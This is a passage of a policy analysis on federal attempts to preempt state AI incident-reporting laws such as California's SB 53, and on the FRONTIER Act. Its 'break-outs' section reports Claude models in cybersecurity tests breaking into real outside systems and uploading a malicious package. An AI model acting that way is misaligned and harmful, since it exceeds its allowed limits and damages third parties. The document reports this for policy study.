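One of those parts concerns BEAD, the broadband program that Senator Cruz had tried to use. The order makes states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for "non-deployment" funds, meaning BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. About $21 billion remains in the program. No state is currently ineligible under this provision because there is no list yet.

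The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, missed its March deadline for explaining the condition. In September it directed some of the remaining money to homes and businesses that still lack service, and put off guidance on other uses until it knows what that round will cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) describes steps that could run to June 2027 if each takes the maximum time. It also cites one outside estimate that the round will cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave the federal government less money that it could threaten to withhold from states.

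It is unclear whether the condition would survive in court. The 2025 moratorium would have changed the BEAD statute, whereas the order has to work within the existing one. Bullock pointed to a close parallel in which the Department of Transportation had tied its grants to cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that this exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Bullock still declined to predict how a court would rule on BEAD. He also said that the threat of a delay of several years might deter some states, though probably not California or New York, which can better afford to lose the money.

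A separate clause, which could affect incident reporting more directly, directs every agency to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's "binding agreement" not to enforce a conflicting AI law while the grant runs. Agencies do not have to wait for the Commerce list to do this. If California signed such an agreement covering SB 53, developers would still be required to report incidents, but the state would have promised not to penalize them for failing to do so. Such agreements would have nearly the same effect as the moratorium, but they would be made grant by grant. There is no indication that California has signed one.

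### The FCC's reporting standard

Section 6 of the order bears most directly on incident reports. It tells the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He must do so within 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws it considers onerous. Asked about preemption, Carr said the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. Commerce has not yet identified those laws, so the 90 days have not started, and the FCC does not appear to have begun the proceeding.

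Unlike the moratorium, Section 6 of the order could lead to a federal reporting rule in place of the state ones. The order does not specify what developers would report, to whom or how soon, or whether internal events would count. Its wording would equally allow a standard requiring a yearly description of a model's intended uses or one requiring prompt notice of a stolen model.

The larger problem is the FCC's authority. Bullock knew of no statute that lets the FCC impose reporting duties on AI developers, and without one it cannot preempt the states' duties. The Communications Act covers "telecommunications services" and "information services", and on his reading of the precedents AI systems are neither. He cited Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but called the attempt to stretch the act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility". EPIC (2026) made the same objection in the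 FCC's earlier wireline inquiry.

Bullock suggested a more modest reading, in which the FCC drafts a standard for Congress to enact. Even without preemption, a sufficiently strict FCC standard could become an alternative way to comply with SB 53 if Cal OES designated it, because California's deference clause covers federal guidance as well as regulations.

### The FTC's statement on truthful outputs

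The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after the deadline, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. If a state makes companies liable when an AI system's decisions disadvantage a protected group, a company might steer its model's answers to avoid liability. Under the proposal, such steering may deceive consumers who expect accurate answers, even if the company does it to obey state law. The proposal concludes that Section 5 impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act to the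 extent that the two conflict, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law and had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the proposal itself violates the First Amendment because it would make the commission a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). The FTC also concedes in the proposal that a company may be able to avoid deception by telling users truthfully what its model aims to do. This weakens the case for conflict, because such a company could often obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception.

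Whoever is right about Colorado, the theory does not apply to incident reporting, because a report to Cal OES does not change what a model tells its users. The statement was still only a proposal in late November, and SB 53's reporting duty would stand even if the commission adopted it and every court agreed with it.

### The Colorado suits

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which targeted "algorithmic discrimination", is the only state law that the order names. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the act, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law.

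The Justice Department claimed that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. It did not argue preemption. Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's Democratic attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to suspend the case's deadlines.

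The court did not rule on the merits. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which in EPIC's view dropped many important safety and testing requirements. This is the closest the administration has come to a victory over a state AI law, but it is weak evidence of how California would respond, because Polis disliked the original act so much that he supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. An equal-protection claim also has no obvious application to a law that requires every large developer to answer the same questions about stolen weights and models that escape control.

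### Could a court strike down a confidential incident report?

The task force could still sue over SB 53 or the RAISE Act on other grounds. The order suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws or that the laws violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause. Its instructions to the Commerce Department add a possible First Amendment challenge.

Existing federal regulations would preempt a state's reporting duty only if one of them conflicted with it. No federal rule forbids a developer from telling California about a safety failure, and the Action Plan's measures are voluntary, so they create no conflict. Even a valid federal reporting rule would not automatically override the state's, because a company can usually send two reports. Bullock added that companies could have sued on preemption grounds themselves if they had a good case, and as of November 2025 he knew of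 no such suit against the most prominent state AI laws.

The Commerce Clause argument, which the Center for American Progress traces to Andreessen Horowitz, is that state AI laws burden the national market too heavily. It relies on a limit on state power that courts call the "dormant" Commerce Clause because it applies even where Congress has not acted. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California animal welfare law despite its large effects on farmers elsewhere.

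FEE, a free-market foundation, still considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act "particularly open to challenge". It argues that they regulate labs before a model is deployed in the state, and that the protection they give the state's own residents is "diffuse at best". This argument has some force for internal events. New York could ask a San Francisco company about a failure in a Texas data center, involving a model that no New Yorker has used. The usual defense of state internet laws does little to answer this objection. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* stresses that online companies can now adapt their products state by state, but nobody trains a separate frontier model for each state.

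A developer under a reporting duty can still train the same model in the same way, and need only send a short statement if something goes badly wrong. A court seems unlikely to find so small a burden clearly excessive, particularly when the claimed benefit is safety, an area where *Pike* itself recognized local regulation. FEE's objection is stronger against the laws' other provisions, such as their safety frameworks, which may affect how a company works everywhere.

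Compelled speech is the more interesting problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California held that the First Amendment applied even to confidential reports that online businesses had to prepare for the state, and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. But those reports called for opinions on whether children might encounter harmful content, which drew the state into judging speech. An SB 53 incident report mostly states facts about an event, much like the reports of workplace deaths that employers already file with safety regulators. The periodic summaries of internal-use risk seem somewhat more vulnerable to challenge because they convey a company's judgment about what might happen, though that judgment concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than which opinions children should read.

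### The March framework and the position in December 2026

The order's remaining instruction was to write a legislative recommendation, which the White House published as a framework on March 20, 2026. Axios called the four-page document more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The framework asked Congress for a national AI standard that would preempt some state laws but leave states powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and government procurement. The Wilson Center's list of the framework's requests does not include a federal duty to report safety incidents. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". It has no legal force until Congress acts on it.

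Executive pressure may have had more effect on bills than on enacted laws. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to alter AI bills it disliked. If a legislature drops a reporting duty because of this pressure, courts never get to rule on it. Yet Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, Illinois passed a frontier law in 2026, and by June the states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

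As of early December 2026, none of these steps has suspended a state duty to report AI safety incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that no court had ruled on the administration's preemption theories. Developers must still report to California under SB 53, and New York's reporting duty begins on January 1, 2027.

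## Federal bills that would replace the state reporting duties

Congress, unlike the agencies, could replace the state reporting duties outright with a federal one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed this in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and it gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. Reports would have gone to both federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft also protected whistleblowers from retaliation.

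The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed that the draft's rules for frontier models closely tracked those of California, New York and Illinois. Most of the criticism was about preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" in a press statement, and Roll Call reported his complaint that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption would be a good first step.

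### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses California's computing threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. It also keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement from two of them.

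| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft, nobody injured | Not reportable by itself | Reportable |
| Loss of control, nobody injured | Not reportable by itself | Reportable, but the bill does not define "loss of control" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Model deceives its developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same conditions |
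| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Internal-use summaries | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify | Same, but the Under Secretary must agree to any other schedule |
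| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day, all frontier developers |
| State access | Cal OES receives reports and summaries; the state Attorney General can sue | Any state attorney general who opts in receives both and can sue |

For internal events, this duty is much stronger than California's. A company would have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights within three days, whether or not anyone was harmed. The 24-hour rule would also cover more than California's, because it would apply to a runaway model that endangered lives even before anyone was injured. A developer that delayed a report by 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

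Under the FRONTIER Act, a different group of companies would submit the internal-use summaries. SB 53 defines large developers by revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act sets a much lower revenue threshold, $50 million over three years, but would cover only companies that also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the same period. It would therefore include companies that spend heavily on AI before they have much revenue.

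The bill would also give the government a source of information besides the company. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess how they handle catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The assessors would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend the model's development or internal use. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to act on the reports it receives.

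State attorneys general may opt in for access "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary *may* issue, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing them. An Under Secretary who never issued the regulations could argue that no state had a way to opt in. The US Attorney General could also take over enforcement, because a federal suit blocks new state suits over the same violations and pauses any already under way.

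### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits, or transparency about catastrophic risk. SB 53 is already in force, so it is unclear whether its obligations count as "new".

If "new" means "later than this act", California, New York and Illinois keep their existing laws. The word "enforce" fits that reading, since Congress could have meant to stop states from enforcing future laws. If "new" means "additional to the federal duties", the existing laws are preempted too. The sponsors evidently intend the second meaning. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. But a sponsor's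 summary is not law, and the presumption against displacing state law favors the states. A court would probably still find the state reporting duties preempted, because section 9 defines its subject as reporting "to any State", which is hard to reconcile with leaving three such duties in place. The sponsors could avoid leaving the question to a court by deleting "new" or adding a date.

Even under the reading that favors the states, they could keep their existing laws but not change them. California could not remove SB 53's injury requirement, so the changes that OpenAI and others sought after the Hugging Face hack would come too late.

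The preempted area is also wider than the federal duty. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of four kinds of event involving frontier models. Section 9 would stop states from requiring reports of any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the "material failure of a safety mitigation", and of other events in development, training or evaluation that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm. If a developer's monitoring system failed for a month but nobody lost control of the model, the federal duty would not cover the failure and no state could require a report of it, so in this respect the bill is a ceiling in Carson's sense.

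Section 9 may also apply well beyond frontier AI. Its incident-reporting provision refers to "an AI model" of any size, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds one. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson warned that drafting problems could extend preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. For example, a state might be able to require reports of a diagnostic model's dangerous errors only from the hospitals using it, not from its maker. The bill exempts generally applicable laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing. The section's headings also refer to "frontier AI", which might persuade a court to read it more narrowly.

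### The gap before federal reporting starts

Section 9 has no start date, so by default it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Developers might not be able to start reporting under the federal duty until later, because they must send their reports through a channel that the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up. If Congress had enacted the bill on the day it was introduced, the deadline for opening the channel would have been January 19, 2027.

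For up to six months, then, neither level of government could count on receiving a report. The 24-hour rule is an exception, because those alerts go to law enforcement and do not depend on the new channel. The gap could also last longer than six months. The Under Secretary's office does not exist yet, and the Commerce Department, which would house it, has already missed its deadline for listing onerous state AI laws by most of a year. (If "new" means only "later", SB 53 would stay in force throughout and there would be no gap.)

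Carson made a similar complaint about the outside assessors. He expects that market to take years to develop, while preemption would be immediate and permanent. Even some supporters want the timing changed. In an endorsement included in a release republished by Capitol Releases, one supporter asked the sponsors to make sure "that state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". The sponsors could easily write this into the bill by having section 9 take effect for incident reporting on the day the federal channel opens.

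Critics also warn that preemption could survive if courts struck down the federal duties. The bill doesn't address this, and courts usually remove only the invalid part of a statute unless Congress clearly would not have wanted the rest. For example, if a developer successfully challenged the internal-use summaries as compelled speech, section 9 could still prevent California from requiring its own summaries. Congress could avoid this by ending preemption in any area where courts strike down the federal duty.

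The July bill omits the whistleblower protection that was in the June draft. According to Capitol Releases, the bill grew out of what its sponsors called the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, which may be why it leaves out the employment rules. Carson's group objected that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. That is slightly too strong, since employees, like any member of the public, could use the confidential channel for critical safety incidents. But the Under Secretary must review developers' reports and is only permitted, not required, to review the public's, and nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who used the channel. SB 53's whistleblower chapter might survive, because section 9 of the bill covers disclosure and reporting "by a developer", not by its staff.

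### The 2026 break-outs as a test case

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models being tested had gained access to real computer systems belonging to outsiders. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited one of these incidents in a release supporting the FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases. Would the developers have had to report these incidents?

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks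 recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

On those facts, none of SB 53's triggers applies:

- **Weights.** The models entered other people's systems. Nobody gained access to the models' own weights, and SB 53 would have required an injury as well.
- **Catastrophic harm.** The damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion.
- **Loss of control.** Even if this was a loss of control, it caused no known death or injury.
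- **Deception.** A model that conceals nothing from its developer has not used deceptive techniques against it. The exclusion for tests is not what decides the matter, since these tests were designed to elicit hacking and not deception.

New York would get no report either, because the final RAISE Act copies these triggers. New York's original bill covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, so it might have required a report if these events showed an increased risk of critical harm. Cal OES also concluded that OpenAI's Hugging Face hack did not require a report.

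The FRONTIER Act's triggers for weights, catastrophic harm and deception would not have applied to the break-ins, for much the same reasons. Anthropic's duty to report would therefore have depended on "loss of control", which the bill does not define. If a developer loses control whenever a model acts outside the limits set for it, Anthropic would have had 72 hours to report each break-in. If control means the ability to stop the model, Anthropic could argue that its staff never lost it, and that the models were doing their assigned task on a network that humans had misconfigured.

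Other parts of the bill support different readings. Section 9 refers to "loss of control over a *deployed* model", and a developer could argue that the reporting duty has the same limit. But the definition of a critical safety incident does not contain the word "deployed", and the reporting form must state whether an incident involved internal use, so the broader reading seems better. The "reasonable belief" standard doesn't resolve this, because it helps when a company is unsure what happened. Anthropic knew what had happened, and its uncertainty would be about the law. The bill does not expressly authorize the Under Secretary to settle the definition by regulation. Because penalties accrue daily, a cautious company would probably report anyway.

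### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, 2026, Trahan announced revisions that deal with several of these problems. They would make the bill's preemption a floor instead of a ceiling, so states could set stricter requirements, and they would address near misses and models that deceive their developers.

A near-miss rule would matter most for cases like Anthropic's, because officials would only have to decide whether the company had come close to a serious incident, not whether it had lost control. The value of the change on deception depends on its wording. The July bill already covers deception but keeps California's condition that it materially increase catastrophic risk. Dropping that condition would cover many more internal events.

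If the federal law were a floor, states could require more than it does. California could require reports of failed safeguards or its own copy of each report. SB 53's current incident rules would become largely redundant, since the federal duty is stricter on nearly every point, but California could still improve them. It would also still have its own law if a later Congress repealed the federal one. The drawback is that developers might again face several sets of rules. For incident reports the added burden is small, because a company can send California the report it has already written for the federal government. The burden would be larger for audits, because two states might require different methods.

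A floor may also make the bill harder to pass. The administration and much of the industry want federal legislation largely to end the patchwork of state laws, but a floor would still let states add their own requirements.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, presented an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline has no operative clauses, so its effect on SB 53 will depend on how the bill is drafted. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. A federal reporting duty of this kind can operate alongside the state ones unless Congress adds a preemption clause.

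### Supporters, opponents and prospects

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines" and that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of government. The first point supports a federal reporting duty but doesn't show that states must give up theirs. The second is more persuasive, because a company that expects the rules to change with every election has little reason to build a reporting system around them.

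Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, endorsed the bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption in the July rewrite. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes but still wanted preemption fixed. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had also objected to the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

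AI companies' positions on the bill are less clear than they were on the moratorium. Anthropic and OpenAI both have reasons to favor a single federal reporting duty, since much of the bill resembles the transparency standard that Anthropic proposed in 2025, and OpenAI has moved from seeking preemption to asking for stronger rules. But neither position implies support for letting outside assessors see unredacted records or letting the Secretary of Commerce halt a training run.

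The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other AI bills or related measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

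The November midterms leave the sponsors very little time to pass their bills. Any that have not become law expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. New York's reporting duty takes effect two days earlier, on January 1.
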